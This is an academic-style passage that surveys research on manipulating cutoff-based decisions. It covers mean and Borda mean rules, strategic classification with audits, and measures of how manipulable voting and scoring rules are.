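Because distances from the mean cancel, cutting there also keeps the students within each group similar. A student below the mean is closer, in total distance, to the students in the lower group than to those in the higher one, so moving him up would increase the differences within the groups. It is essential to require that nobody in the lower group outscores anybody in the higher one. In an example from Duddy and colleagues, five students have 0, 2, 2, 2 and 5 votes. Without the requirement, the differences within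 groups would be smallest if the best and worst students shared a group, which no school would want. With it, they are smallest when the cutoff is the mean of 2.2, which separates the best student from the other four.

Duddy and colleagues prove that the mean rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The rule is *neutral*, meaning that it judges every candidate by the same criterion.
- It is *faithful*, meaning that a lone evaluator gets exactly the division she proposes.
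- It is *cancellative*, meaning that all candidates tie if each has as many yes votes as no votes.
- It is *consistent*. If one set of evaluators puts a candidate in the higher group, and a separate set agrees or leaves it tied, then the two sets together put it in the higher group. The same holds for the lower group.

The main step in the proof is to give all of a candidate's rivals the same vote total. It does this by creating copies of the electorate in which the candidate keeps its own votes while its rivals rotate through one another's vote totals. By neutrality and consistency, pooling the copies can't change the verdict on the candidate. In the pooled electorate, all the rivals have the same total, so the candidate is ahead of them all, behind them all, or level with them all. It is ahead exactly when its original total exceeded the rivals' average, which is the same as exceeding the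 average of the whole field.

None of the four conditions concerns false reports. An ordinary majority vote on each candidate meets all four. Only the requirement that the result divide the field excludes it, because a majority vote can put everyone in the higher group. A panel that doesn't need to divide the field can therefore have all four properties without making its verdict on a candidate depend on that candidate's rivals.

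An evaluator can manipulate the mean rule by withdrawing support from safe candidates. Suppose seven evaluators judge four candidates, and one of them honestly approves of the first three. If she votes honestly, the totals are 4, 6, 6 and 1, and the average is 4.25, so the first candidate falls just below it. If she votes only for him, the totals become 4, 5, 5 and 1. The average drops to 3.75, and all three candidates she approves of are above it.

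Extra yes votes can also backfire. Duddy and colleagues describe a panel of four who choose among 20 job applicants. Three panelists say yes to five applicants each and the fourth says yes to four, with no overlap. The average is 19/20 of a vote per applicant, so the panel invites all 19 applicants who have a vote. If the fourth panelist also says yes to the last applicant and to one a colleague has already approved, the average rises to 21/20, and only the applicant with two votes gets an interview. Her two extra votes eliminate 18 people, including all four of her original choices.

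Duddy and colleagues use this example to warn against the mean rule when the size of the shortlist matters. They suggest instead averaging the number of applicants each panelist approves, rounding that average to a whole number, and inviting that many of the applicants with the most votes. The panel would then invite five people both before and after the two extra votes, though it would need a way to break the many ties.

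### Rankings and the Borda mean rule

Evaluators can have much less control over the mean when they submit rankings. Under the Borda mean rule, a ballot that ranks five candidates gives them 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 points. Every ballot adds up to zero, so the average total is always zero. The more familiar version of Borda scoring gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points instead, so with three voters the average total is always 6. Either way, the number of candidates and voters determines the cutoff.

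A voter can't raise or lower this cutoff, so she has to manipulate the result by rearranging her ranking. In the example with totals of 12, 6, −6, −6 and −6, all three voters rank the same candidate second. If one of them moves him to last place, he loses 6 points and the three candidates below him gain 2 each, which makes the totals 12, 0, −4, −4 and −4. His total now equals the average, so the rule treats approving and rejecting him as tied. If a second voter does the same, his total falls to −6, and the rule rejects him.

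A voter can do less for several favorites at once with a ranking than with free scoring, because only one of them can be first. But unless the organizers allow ties, she must also put one candidate above another even when she considers them equally good.

The constant cutoff does not protect against decoys. Each new candidate whom all three voters rank last adds 3 points to every original candidate's total, one for each voter who prefers that candidate to the newcomer. If the organizers added three such decoys to the example, the original totals would rise to 21, 15, 3, 3 and 3. All five original candidates would then be above zero, so the rule would approve them all, including three it had rejected before, even though no voter had changed her mind about any of the five.

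Brandl and Peters prove that the Borda mean rule is the only rule with four properties, two of which are neutrality and a mild form of faithfulness. The third, *reinforcement*, requires that if two separate electorates have some possible results in common, merging them leaves exactly those results possible. The fourth, the *quasi-Condorcet property*, requires that a candidate who ties with every rival in head-to-head majority comparisons can go in either group. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick had earlier used the same four properties to characterize a well-known method for combining rankings into a single ranking.

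The proof by Brandl and Peters covers rankings, including those with ties, but not ballots on which voters only mark each candidate yes or no. On such ballots the two rules give the same result. A candidate's Borda score is then m times the difference between its number of yes votes and the average number, so it is positive exactly when the candidate has more yes votes than average.

The Borda mean rule always passes a candidate that beats every rival head to head, which voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner*, because a Borda score is the sum of the candidate's majorities over all its rivals. Adding decoys or changing how voters rank the rivals among themselves cannot keep such a candidate out, as long as it still wins every comparison. A candidate that loses every comparison always fails. For other candidates, the result depends on the size of the majorities and on which rivals are in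 the field.

### Cutting at the mean repeatedly

A panel that needs a single winner can apply the cutoff repeatedly. Under *Nanson's rule*, it eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average, recalculates the scores among those who remain, and repeats. Brandl and Peters observe that stopping after the first round gives roughly the Borda mean rule. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average score, so it survives every round until it is the last candidate left.

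*Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) compares this rule with Baldwin's, which eliminates only the lowest scorer in each round. The University of Melbourne has used these elimination methods. Marquette, Michigan, also used them until 1933, when it repealed them because the counting was complex and expensive.

Recalculating the scores after each elimination uses information that a single cut ignores. In an example from Goto and Nakada, three voters rank three candidates, whose scores are 2, 2 and −4. The third candidate drops out, and a head-to-head vote between the other two decides the winner. A different set of rankings produces the same scores and first elimination, but the other finalist wins. A voter who wants to manipulate the outcome must therefore predict both who will clear the first cutoff and what will happen after each elimination.

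This seems to make manipulation harder. Goto and Nakada cite a 2011 proof that manipulating either rule is *NP-hard*, which means no known method is guaranteed to find a successful false ballot quickly as the number of candidates grows. They also cite a 2006 finding that, with three candidates, the two rules are less susceptible to manipulation than rules that add up points for each position. The second result is more relevant to a small panel, because its members could check every possible ballot. Even in large elections, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a simple method might still succeed most of the time, as LeGrand points out about a similar result.

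### The voter's own average

An approval voter can also set her cutoff at the average of her own values for the candidates. Suppose a group must choose one winner, each voter may approve as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. One voter values the four candidates at 10, 6, 4 and 0. She should approve the first and reject the last, but whether she should approve the middle two is less obvious.

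Her ballot matters only when candidates are tied or nearly tied for first place. If she knows nothing about the other voters, she can treat every pair of candidates as equally likely to be in that position. The value of approving a candidate is then proportional to the sum of its advantages and disadvantages against its rivals. For her second choice, these are −4, +2 and +6, which add up to +4. For her third choice, they are −6, −2 and +4, which add up to −4. So she should approve her first two choices and reject the others.

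In general, this sum is m times the difference between a candidate's value and the average value of all m candidates, which is 5 here. She therefore does best by approving every candidate above her own average. LeGrand notes that this agrees with voting scholar Samuel Merrill's theory for voters who know nothing about the candidates' chances.

Better information changes where she should set the cutoff. If polls show that her first and second choices are the two leaders, she should approve only the first, because approving both would not help the first beat the second. If her third and fourth choices are the leaders, she should approve her top three, to help keep out the fourth. Both choices follow a rule of thumb that LeGrand reports from advocates of approval voting, which is to approve the leader she prefers and everyone she likes more than that leader.

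A more cautious voter might keep her original ballot as long as it includes only one of the two leaders. If her first and third choices are ahead, she would still approve her first two choices, while under the rule of thumb she would approve only the first. Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, who helped develop approval voting, described two versions of this cautious approach.

Decoys can also affect a voter's own average. If two more candidates whom she values at 0 join the race, her average falls from 5 to 3.33, and under the formula she now approves her third choice. But the formula assumes that every candidate is a serious contender. A voter who realizes that the newcomers have no chance should leave them out of the calculation and vote as before.

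Voters don't always do what the theory recommends. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 104 people voted in approval elections with one to three winners. Participants could see how much each candidate was worth to them and how many votes it had so far, but in some elections a few votes were still missing. In many situations, most participants neither approved every candidate with a positive value nor chose the ballot with the highest expected value. An organizer who assumes that voters will calculate an ideal cutoff may therefore overestimate how skillfully they manipulate.

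Software could calculate the cutoff for voters. In *declared-strategy voting*, which Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron proposed in 1996, voters submit ratings and a strategy, and a computer uses them to cast ballots in a series of simulated rounds. The hope was that voters would have no reason to lie about their ratings if the system strategized for them. LeGrand examines several strategies for such a system, including one that approves every candidate rated above the voter's average rating.

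That strategy places almost no restriction on the voter. If she rates the candidates she wants to approve 1 and the rest 0, her average lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the computer approves exactly the candidates she chose. She can't use it to approve everyone or no one, but neither ballot would affect who wins. The voter with values of 10, 6, 4 and 0 can use the strategy when she learns that her first two choices are leading. If she rated honestly, the computer would approve both, but if she rates the first 1 and everyone else 0, it approves only the first.

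The same trick works on a grant panel that turns each reviewer's scores into votes for or against, using her own average as the cutoff, and then applies a quota. This corrects for differences in leniency and spread, because neither changes which proposals are above a reviewer's average. But a reviewer who honestly scores four proposals 9, 9, 9 and 7 votes against the last one, even if she would gladly fund it. One who scores them 9, 4, 2 and 0 votes for the second, even if she thinks it is poor. The second reviewer can correct this by reporting 10, 0, 0 and 0, but the first cannot vote for all four proposals unless she gives them the same score and the panel counts a score equal to her average as a yes.

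## Manipulation by those who are scored

A candidate who knows the cutoff can try to raise her own score without influencing the evaluators. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) notes that children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. But if a school used this fact to choose its students, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper set out the standard model of *strategic classification*, the study of how people change the information a decision rule uses and how to choose rules that account for this.

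### The best response to a cutoff

The organizer publishes a cutoff T, and each candidate then decides whether to raise her score. Her *true score* s is the one she would get if she did nothing. She values acceptance at V and gives up k for each point of apparent improvement.

If her true score already reaches the cutoff, she has no reason to act. Otherwise, passing costs k(T − s), so she raises her score if that is less than V, which means her true score is less than V/k below the cutoff. She stops exactly at the cutoff because further points would cost more and gain her nothing.

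Suppose V is 2, k is 1 and the cutoff is 6. A candidate with a true score of 5 spends 1 to appear at 6 and gains 1 overall. A candidate at 3 would have to spend 3, more than the 2 that passing is worth, so she doesn't raise her score. A candidate at exactly 4 would break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that she doesn't raise hers either. Everyone with a true score above 4 therefore passes, and those between 4 and 6 all appear at exactly 6. Statistical tests can look for this crowding.

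The organizer can undo this by raising the published cutoff by V/k, here from 6 to 8. Candidates still inflate their scores, but only those with true scores above 6 can now profit from reaching the cutoff, so the true standard is 6 again. A candidate at exactly 6 breaks even, so an organizer who wants her to pass should publish a cutoff just under 8.

The correction works because a candidate with a higher true score always has less distance to cover. Hardt and colleagues extend it to candidates with many features, if the costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that each state, such as owning 100 books, has its own price, and moving between states costs the difference. The organizer can then reduce all the features to one number and learn a nearly optimal cutoff from examples. For costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard.

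Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. But the researchers modeled the spammers' costs themselves, and an organizer who misjudges V/k by a wide margin will set the wrong cutoff. If each point costs 2, candidates can climb only one point, and a cutoff of 8 rejects qualified candidates who start between 6 and 7. If each point costs 0.5, they can climb four points, and the same cutoff admits everyone who starts above 4.

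Hardt and colleagues doubt that a cutoff can be kept secret for long, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions.

### Who pays for a higher cutoff

If the cutoff is 6, only unqualified candidates with true scores between 4 and 6 inflate their scores, whereas raising it to 8 means that only qualified candidates between 6 and 8 do so. A candidate with a true score of 6.5 must then inflate her score by 1.5 points to be accepted, even though she is qualified.

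*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* as the average cost that qualified candidates must bear to pass. The table shows the social burden for the running example, assuming that qualified candidates are spread evenly between 6 and 10.

| Published cutoff | True scores that pass | Unqualified candidates who pass | Social burden |
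|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Above 4 | Those between 4 and 6 | 0 |
| 7 | Above 5 | Those between 5 and 6 | 0.125 |
| 8 | Above 6 | None | 0.5 |

The burden grows faster than the cutoff because a higher cutoff increases both the number of qualified candidates who must raise their scores and the amount by which each must raise them. Here, the second one-point rise adds three times as much burden as the first. Milli and colleagues prove that any cutoff more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming also imposes a greater burden, at least when larger score increases take more effort. They argue that an organizer should often choose a cutoff between that one and the most accurate one. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid agency has to stop false claims from using up its supplies, but the people who most need help may find it very hard to prove their need.

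The burden is also uneven when raising a score takes some candidates more effort or money than others. Milli and colleagues show that if each point takes one group κ times as much as another, and the two groups' true scores have the same distribution, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the second group's burden. Raising the cutoff increases that burden and therefore widens the gap.

Milli and colleagues illustrate a related problem with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher cutoff left more of them needing to raise their scores. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of raising a score by one point, so the study doesn't show how much borrowers actually pay.

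Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, examine how manipulation affects decisions. Suppose everyone with a true score of at least 6 should be approved, but one group can raise its scores by up to two points and the other by only one, because each point is twice as hard for the second group to gain. The right published cutoff is then 8 for the first group and 7 for the second. If the organizer must publish a single cutoff, 8 wrongly rejects members of the second group with true scores between 6 and 7, while 7 wrongly admits members of the first group with true scores between 5 and 6. A cutoff of 7.5 makes some of both errors. Hu and colleagues prove that under any cutoff a sensible organizer would choose, any wrongful admissions are in the first group and any wrongful rejections are in the second.

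Subsidizing the group with higher costs can hurt both groups. Suppose the organizer starts with a cutoff of 7 because it considers wrongful rejections slightly worse than wrongful admissions. It then pays half of the second group's costs, so that everyone pays 1 per point. The organizer raises the cutoff to 8, which now sorts both groups perfectly. In the second group, a candidate at 6.5 used to pay 1 and now pays 1.5, and one at 7 used to pass for free and now pays 1. Nobody in that group gains. In the first group, candidates between 5 and 6 no longer pass, and those between 6 and 8 pay more. Only the organizer benefits, and only if the subsidy costs less than the errors it prevents. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist but don't claim that every subsidy works this way.

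### Gaming and real improvement

The calculations so far assume that every added point is fake. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes this assumption as classical and relaxes it. But a student can also raise a test score by learning the subject. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), each candidate can manipulate, improve or do nothing when the organizer announces a cutoff.

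If faking points and earning them lead to the same visible score, a candidate who cares only about acceptance takes the easier route. Suppose faking a point takes 1 unit of effort and earning one takes 0.8. With a cutoff of 6 and acceptance worth 2 units, everyone who starts above 3.5 passes, and those who start below 6 really improve to 6. If earning a point takes 1.2 units instead, everyone who starts below 6 and passes does so by faking. Making acceptance more valuable wouldn't help, because it would bring more candidates up to the cutoff without changing which route is easier.

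Raising the cutoff to 8 can therefore backfire if candidates would have met the lower cutoff by improving. Those between 3.5 and 5.5 would give up instead of becoming qualified, and those between 6 and 8 would have to do extra work to be accepted. Before correcting for gaming, an organizer needs to know whether the cutoff leads candidates to game their scores or to improve.

The decision maker can also change which criteria it uses. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models an organizer who chooses a set of criteria to approve many good loans and few bad ones. Each candidate then meets those criteria in whatever way takes the least effort. A criterion that candidates can easily fake may be worth dropping, even if it would be informative about candidates who didn't change their behavior to meet it.

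Repeated decisions can favor improvement because real skills last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies candidates who move up and down through a series of levels. In a single round, a candidate never improves if earning a point takes more effort than faking one. Over many rounds, the effort of earning a point is in effect multiplied by 1 − βγ, where β measures how much she values the future, γ measures how much of her improvement she keeps, and both are below 1. If earning a point takes 1.5 units of effort, faking one takes 1, and β and γ are both 0.8, the long-run effort of earning a point is 1.5 × 0.36 = 0.54, well below that of faking one. The candidate may then improve, but only if the organizer sets suitable cutoffs between levels.

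### Competing against the field

Under a mean-relative cutoff, candidates can all work to raise their scores without changing who passes. In the earlier example, four proposals scored 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the first two beat the mean of 4.5. If all four applicants polish their proposals and gain 2 points each, the mean rises to 6.5 and the same two pass.

If only the first and third applicants can afford to do this, the scores become 8, 5, 6 and 3, and the mean rises to 5.5. The third proposal now passes and the second fails, although its score is still 5. Under a fixed cutoff of 4.5, both would have passed.

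An applicant acting alone must gain (μ − s) × m/(m − 1) points to reach the mean, because her own gain also raises it. Here s is her original score, μ is the original mean, and m is the number of applicants. The third applicant starts 0.5 points below the mean, so she needs 0.67 points. If each point costs 1 and acceptance is worth 2, she gains the points and passes along with the first two. The fourth applicant would then need 2.22 points, which would cost more than acceptance is worth, so the process stops.

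The closest formal study, *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021), concerns ranks instead of averages. It models a school with a fixed number of places, whose applicants differ in skill but find the same effort equally burdensome. If reaching a certain score is worthwhile for one applicant, scoring at least as high is worthwhile for anyone more skilled. In equilibrium, every applicant therefore has the same chance of admission as if nobody had made an effort. Unlike an organizer with a fixed cutoff, the school can admit the right people without correcting for effort, but the applicants still have to make that effort. The school can reduce the pressure on them by admitting some partly by lottery, but those it admits will then have lower scores.

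This result carries over only in part. A mean-relative cutoff doesn't fix the number of places, so the third applicant, acting alone, could gain acceptance without taking it from anyone. Liu and colleagues also treat effort as useful to the school, whereas faked points benefit only the candidate. When they give one group worse access to resources, they find that competition amplifies the inequality. In that case, rewards that serve the school better reduce the disadvantaged group's chance of admission.

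Fixed cutoffs don't fully protect candidates from one another either, because the organizer may react to widespread gaming. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) gives the example of loan applicants who inflate their credit scores. A lender may dismiss a few cases as anomalies, but many cases force it to reexamine the whole process, which burdens honest borrowers too.

### Audits as a second instrument

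Raising the cutoff isn't always possible. If the scale ends at 10, an organizer whose true standard is 9 can't publish a cutoff of 11. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) analyze an extreme case in which qualified candidates are at the top of the scale and everyone else can easily fake their way there. If at most half of the candidates are qualified, and accepting an unqualified candidate does as much harm as accepting a qualified one does good, no cutoff does better than rejecting everybody. An organizer may still be able to check the claims behind a score, as lenders do when they verify income and tax authorities do when they audit returns.

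Suppose the cutoff stays at 6, acceptance is worth 2, and each faked point costs 1. An inspection catches a fake with probability p, and a candidate who is caught loses the acceptance and pays a fine of 2, leaving her 4 worse off than if she had escaped detection. If her true score is s and she has no honest way to reach the cutoff, faking is worth s − 4 to her before the risk of inspection, so she stays honest if 4p is at least that much. With p at 25%, candidates with true scores up to 5 stay honest, but those between 5 and 6 still cheat because they have the fewest points to fake. With p at 50%, nobody below 6 gains by cheating, so the true standard is restored and qualified candidates don't have to spend anything to pass.

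Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a candidate stays honest if the probability of detection times what she loses when caught is at least her gain from faking. If she can also improve honestly, this gain is only what she saves by faking instead. In one of their examples, a loan applicant can earn a credential for 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3 or misreport her assets for 0.2. Getting caught leaves her 2 worse off. With a 5% chance of detection, her expected loss from misreporting her assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she does that. At 40%, the expected loss rises to 1.0, and she earns the credential. A 20% chance would have been enough. Audits can thus lead candidates who are able to improve honestly to do so instead of faking, while the others drop out.

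Inspections can also lead to false accusations. If an honest candidate's risk of being falsely accused is a tenth of a cheat's risk of detection, her average loss from the 50% audit is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. That is less than the burden of 0.5 from raising the cutoff to 8, but the advantage disappears if her risk is a quarter of the cheat's, even before counting what the organizer spends on inspections. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that once an audit is just strong enough to stop the gaming, making it stronger only harms honest candidates. If some candidates have little to lose when caught, the organizer may do best with a weaker audit that deters the others and leaves some cheating in place.

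A 50% chance of losing 4 deters manipulation as well as a 10% chance of losing 20. A private firm that ignores the harm to people it wrongly accuses prefers the second because it needs fewer inspections. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a planner who counts this harm would inspect more and punish less, assuming the harm grows faster than the penalty.

Their main results assume that candidates know the inspection rate, that the effort or expense of faking is proportional to the points gained, and that small fakes are as easy to detect as large ones. The last assumption matters near the cutoff, where candidates need only small fakes and gain the most from them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti relax it in simulations and find that audits remain useful unless they miss even large fakes. The simulations use artificial populations, not records of real audits.

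*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who claim benefits or credit by reporting a type, such as an asset bracket. They are penalized for lying only if an audit exposes it. Suppose people are entitled to payments of 1, 2 or 3, and the penalty for a false claim equals the payment. Suppose also that the agency audits half of the claims for 3 and at least a quarter of those for 2. A false claim for 3 is then worth 1.5 on average, and a false claim for 2 is worth at most that. Someone entitled to 1 will claim 3, while someone entitled to 2 does better by telling the truth. To make everyone honest, the agency has to audit more than two-thirds of the claims for 3 and more than half of those for 2.

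Das and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. People below some level of entitlement lie and everyone above it tells the truth, because a given false claim is worth the same to every liar, while honesty is worth more to people entitled to more. In the earlier example, by contrast, the candidates just below the cutoff were the hardest to deter, because they had the fewest points to fake. So where an agency should expect the remaining fraud depends on whether a bigger lie costs more to tell.

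The proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the payment and that the agency announces its audit rates in advance. Das and colleagues also assume that people who are indifferent between reports choose the one that hurts the agency most, so the agency has to audit slightly more than the break-even rate. Under further conditions, the agency gains no advantage by adjusting the audit rates after seeing the reports.

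They also prove that a harsher penalty never makes the agency or the public worse off, which seems to contradict Ebrahimi and Franceschetti. The results differ because audits in this model never penalize an honest person. That is a strong assumption for benefit claims. Das and colleagues mention that people already worry that automated systems will cut off thousands of eligible recipients on suspicion of fraud.

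## Measuring and auditing manipulability

An organizer who has the scores can check whether any one evaluator could have changed the decision. Suppose n evaluators score a proposal from 0 to M, and the organizer approves it if their average is at least a fixed cutoff. An evaluator who gave s could have raised the average by at most (M − s)/n, by reporting M, or lowered it by at most s/n, by reporting 0. If the proposal failed, she could have gotten it approved if (M − s)/n is at least as large as the shortfall. If it passed, she could have gotten it rejected if s/n is larger than the margin.

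Under a mean-relative cutoff, a voter can also change a proposal's margin by changing her scores for the other proposals. She contributes e/n to the margin, where e is her score for the proposal minus her average score across all m proposals. She can raise this difference to at most M(1 − 1/m) by scoring the proposal M and the rest 0, or lower it to −M(1 − 1/m) by scoring the proposal 0 and the rest M. She can therefore raise the margin by up to (M(1 − 1/m) − e)/n or lower it by up to (M(1 − 1/m) + e)/n.

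The table shows both checks applied to earlier examples. We assume that one of the three reviewers scored the four proposals 8, 6, 3 and 3, and that someone applies a cutoff of 0.6 to the five *Videodrome* ratings.

| Decision | Margin | Evaluator | Most she could change it | Could she flip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 7, 7, 3, cutoff 6 | −0.33 | Gave 7 | +1.00 | Yes |
| Scores of 10, 5, 5, cutoff 6 | +0.67 | Gave 5 | −1.67 | Yes |
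| *Videodrome*, cutoff 0.6 | +0.116 | Gave 0.4 | −0.08 | No |
| Second of four proposals, fixed cutoff 4.5 | +0.50 | Gave it 6 | −2.00 | Yes |
| The same proposal, cutoff at the mean | +0.50 | Gave it 6 | −2.83 | Yes |
| The same, changing only her scores for rivals | +0.50 | Gave it 6 | −1.33 | Yes |

On a panel of three, one reviewer can flip almost any decision that isn't lopsided. Setting the cutoff at the mean score of all proposals gives her more power over a single proposal. The range over which she can move its score relative to the cutoff grows from M/n to 2M(1 − 1/m)/n, where M is the width of the scoring scale, n is the number of reviewers and m is the number of proposals. That range is 1.5 times as large with four proposals and nearly twice as large with many. She can't move every proposal this much at once, because her effects across all the proposals add up to zero.

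The scores on file may already be exaggerated. If they are 10, 10 and 0, neither supporter has room to raise her score, so the check seems to clear them both. An auditor can avoid this problem by ignoring the evaluator's own score and adding up the others'. With n evaluators, a cutoff of t and a maximum score of M, the evaluator was *decisive* if the others' total is below n × t but at least n × t − M, because the proposal would then fail if she gave 0 and pass if she gave M. Here n × t is 18. The others' total is 10 for each supporter, so each was decisive. It is 20 for the opponent, so the proposal would have passed whatever he reported.

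A decisive scorer may have no reason to lie. Under cut-then-count with a quota of two, either supporter in the 7, 7 and 3 example is also decisive, but her honest score already gets her the verdict she wants. The check finds decisions that one person could have manipulated, but it doesn't show whether anyone did.

### How many people it takes

The same arithmetic works for groups. If ten reviewers average 6.8 against a cutoff of 6, the proposal's total score is 8 points above what it needs. One reviewer who gave it a 5 can't get it rejected by lowering that score, but two such reviewers acting together can.

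In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko apply this idea to elections in which voters rank the candidates, each rank earns points, and the highest total wins. They divide the gap between the top two candidates by the most that any single voter could close. If every voter picks a ranking at random, the number of manipulators needed grows only with the square root of the number of voters. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, their formula gives an average of about 49 manipulators under plurality voting, where only first choices earn points, and about 85 under Borda scoring, both less than 1% of the electorate.

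A group of this size can still fail if a third candidate overtakes the one it supports. In a six-voter example from Pritchard and Slinko, two voters try to elect their favorite by ranking the leader last, but the points this shifts put their least favorite candidate first. A single proposal judged against a fixed cutoff has no third candidate, so the calculation is exact if enough evaluators want the same verdict.

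Pritchard and Slinko meant to average the size of the smallest group that would succeed in manipulating the result. They found that with three candidates this average grows without limit as the points for second place approach the points for first, which makes such rules look far safer than they are, so they used the simpler ratio instead.

### The share of cases open to manipulation

An organizer choosing a rule before any scores exist can list every possible set of scores and count those in which somebody could gain by misreporting. Shmuel Nitzan (1985) and Jerry Kelly (1993) introduced indices of this kind for voting rules.

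Suppose three reviewers each give a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and each wants acceptance exactly when her honest score is at least 6. There are 1,331 possible sets of honest scores. With a cutoff of 6, at least one reviewer could gain by exaggerating in 417 of these sets (31%) under average-then-cut, and in none under cut-then-count. If the panel's cutoff and the reviewers' own thresholds both rise to 8, the figure for average-then-cut falls to 102 sets (8%).

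These percentages treat every set of scores as equally likely, but real panels give some sets of scores more often than others. With the cutoff at 6, nobody can gain when all three reviewers agree. When two of the three want acceptance, somebody can gain in 73% of cases, and when only one does, in 17%. The index therefore greatly overstates the risk for a panel that usually agrees and greatly understates it for one that often splits two to one. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (Teplova and Ianovski, 2022) makes the same objection to such indices in general. It adds that the figures usually come from simulations with particular numbers of voters and candidates, so they are weak evidence about a rule as a whole.

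### Comparing rules case by case

In 2013, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a way to compare the manipulability of rules without using probabilities. One rule is more manipulable than another if someone can manipulate it in every case where someone can manipulate the other, and in some other cases too. They developed this comparison for matching problems, such as assigning students to schools.

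By this standard, average-then-cut is more manipulable than cut-then-count for the three reviewers, since they can never gain by misreporting under cut-then-count. But the standard can't rank a cutoff of 6 against a cutoff of 8, because each can be manipulated in cases where the other can't. With honest scores of 7, 7 and 3, a supporter can gain by misreporting at a cutoff of 6, while at 8 the proposal fails and nobody wants it to pass. With honest scores of 9, 9 and 5, the proposal misses a cutoff of 8 by one point in total, and either supporter can add that point. At a cutoff of 6 it passes, and the reviewer who gave it a 5 can't stop it.

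Teplova and Ianovski find that the rules within two families of scoring rules can almost never be ranked by how manipulable they are. In the first family, *k-approval*, each voter gives one point to each of her top k candidates. 2-approval can be manipulated in some cases where 1-approval can't. Suppose three voters all rank B first, A second and C third, and ties are broken alphabetically. Under 2-approval, A and B tie and A wins, so one voter can elect B by supporting C instead of A. Under 1-approval, B wins outright and nobody has a reason to lie.

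Now suppose the three rankings are B-C-A, A-B-C and C-B-A. With one vote each, all three candidates tie and A wins the tie-break, so the last voter does better by voting for B. With two votes each, B wins with three points, and no voter can get a result she prefers by voting differently. Teplova and Ianovski construct such pairs of cases for any two k-approval rules, whatever the number of voters and candidates.

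The second family is a shortened form of Borda scoring that gives k points to a voter's first choice, k − 1 to her second, and so on down to zero. These rules can't be ranked by manipulability either, except with only two voters, where scoring more positions generally makes a rule more manipulable.

Arribillaga and Massó's comparison of quotas is less demanding because it considers only which preferences could ever let a voter gain from manipulation. Teplova and Ianovski point out that this method can't distinguish between rules that treat all candidates alike. If one ranking lets a voter gain under such a rule, every other ranking does too, because the candidates can be renamed.

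### How obvious and how safe a lie is

None of these measures accounts for what the manipulator knows. A voter who could gain by manipulating may have no way of knowing it.

*Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) uses an idea from Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill about people who know only the range of results each ballot could lead to. A lie is *obvious* if its best possible result is better than the best from an honest ballot, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from an honest ballot.

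Aziz and Lam prove that k-approval with n voters and m candidates allows obvious lies exactly when n is at most (m − 2)/(m − k). For example, suppose three voters each approve six of eight candidates. Together they can reject at most six, so at least two candidates have everyone's approval, and the oldest of these wins the tie. Suppose also that one voter's sixth choice is the oldest candidate, and her seventh is younger than her first five. If she votes honestly, her sixth choice may win. If she approves her seventh choice instead of her sixth, the winner is at worst her fifth choice.

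Plurality voting allows no obvious lies, although Aziz and Lam note that people generally consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate. Average-then-cut can also pass this test. With three reviewers and a cutoff of 6, the proposal could be accepted or rejected whether a supporter reports her honest score of 7 or exaggerates to 10. Her best and worst cases are the same, so the lie isn't obvious by this definition, even though it can never hurt her and often helps.

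The *RAT-degree* (short for risk-avoiding truthfulness), which Hartman and colleagues introduced in 2025, does pick up this kind of lie. It is the number of other people's reports that someone must know before she has a lie that might help her and can't hurt her. A rule under which no lie ever helps gets n, the highest value. Average-then-cut gets 0, because a supporter can safely report 10 without knowing anyone else's report.

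A mean-relative cutoff also has a RAT-degree of 0. A reviewer can lower her scores for all the proposals she opposes by the same number of points, which raises the margin of every proposal she favors and lowers the margin of every one she opposes. She needs her colleagues' scores only to find the best lie, and the RAT-degree doesn't measure how much better that lie would be.

Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, calculates the degree for quota rules when voters may care about combinations of proposals. If a proposal needs q yes votes out of n, its number is the smaller of q and n − q + 1, and the panel's degree is the lowest of these numbers across its proposals. The department hiring example shows where n − q + 1 comes from. The member most wants to hire the first and third candidates, so her honest ballot leaves out the second. With three voters and a quota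 of two, she can safely add the second candidate once she knows that both colleagues will vote against the first. With a quota of three, she would only need to know that one colleague will vote against the first.

For an odd number of voters, a majority quota therefore takes the most knowledge to manipulate. Arribillaga and Massó, who did not account for what voters know, ranked the same quota among the most manipulable. Yoshimura's result is more relevant to a panel whose members rarely learn one another's votes.

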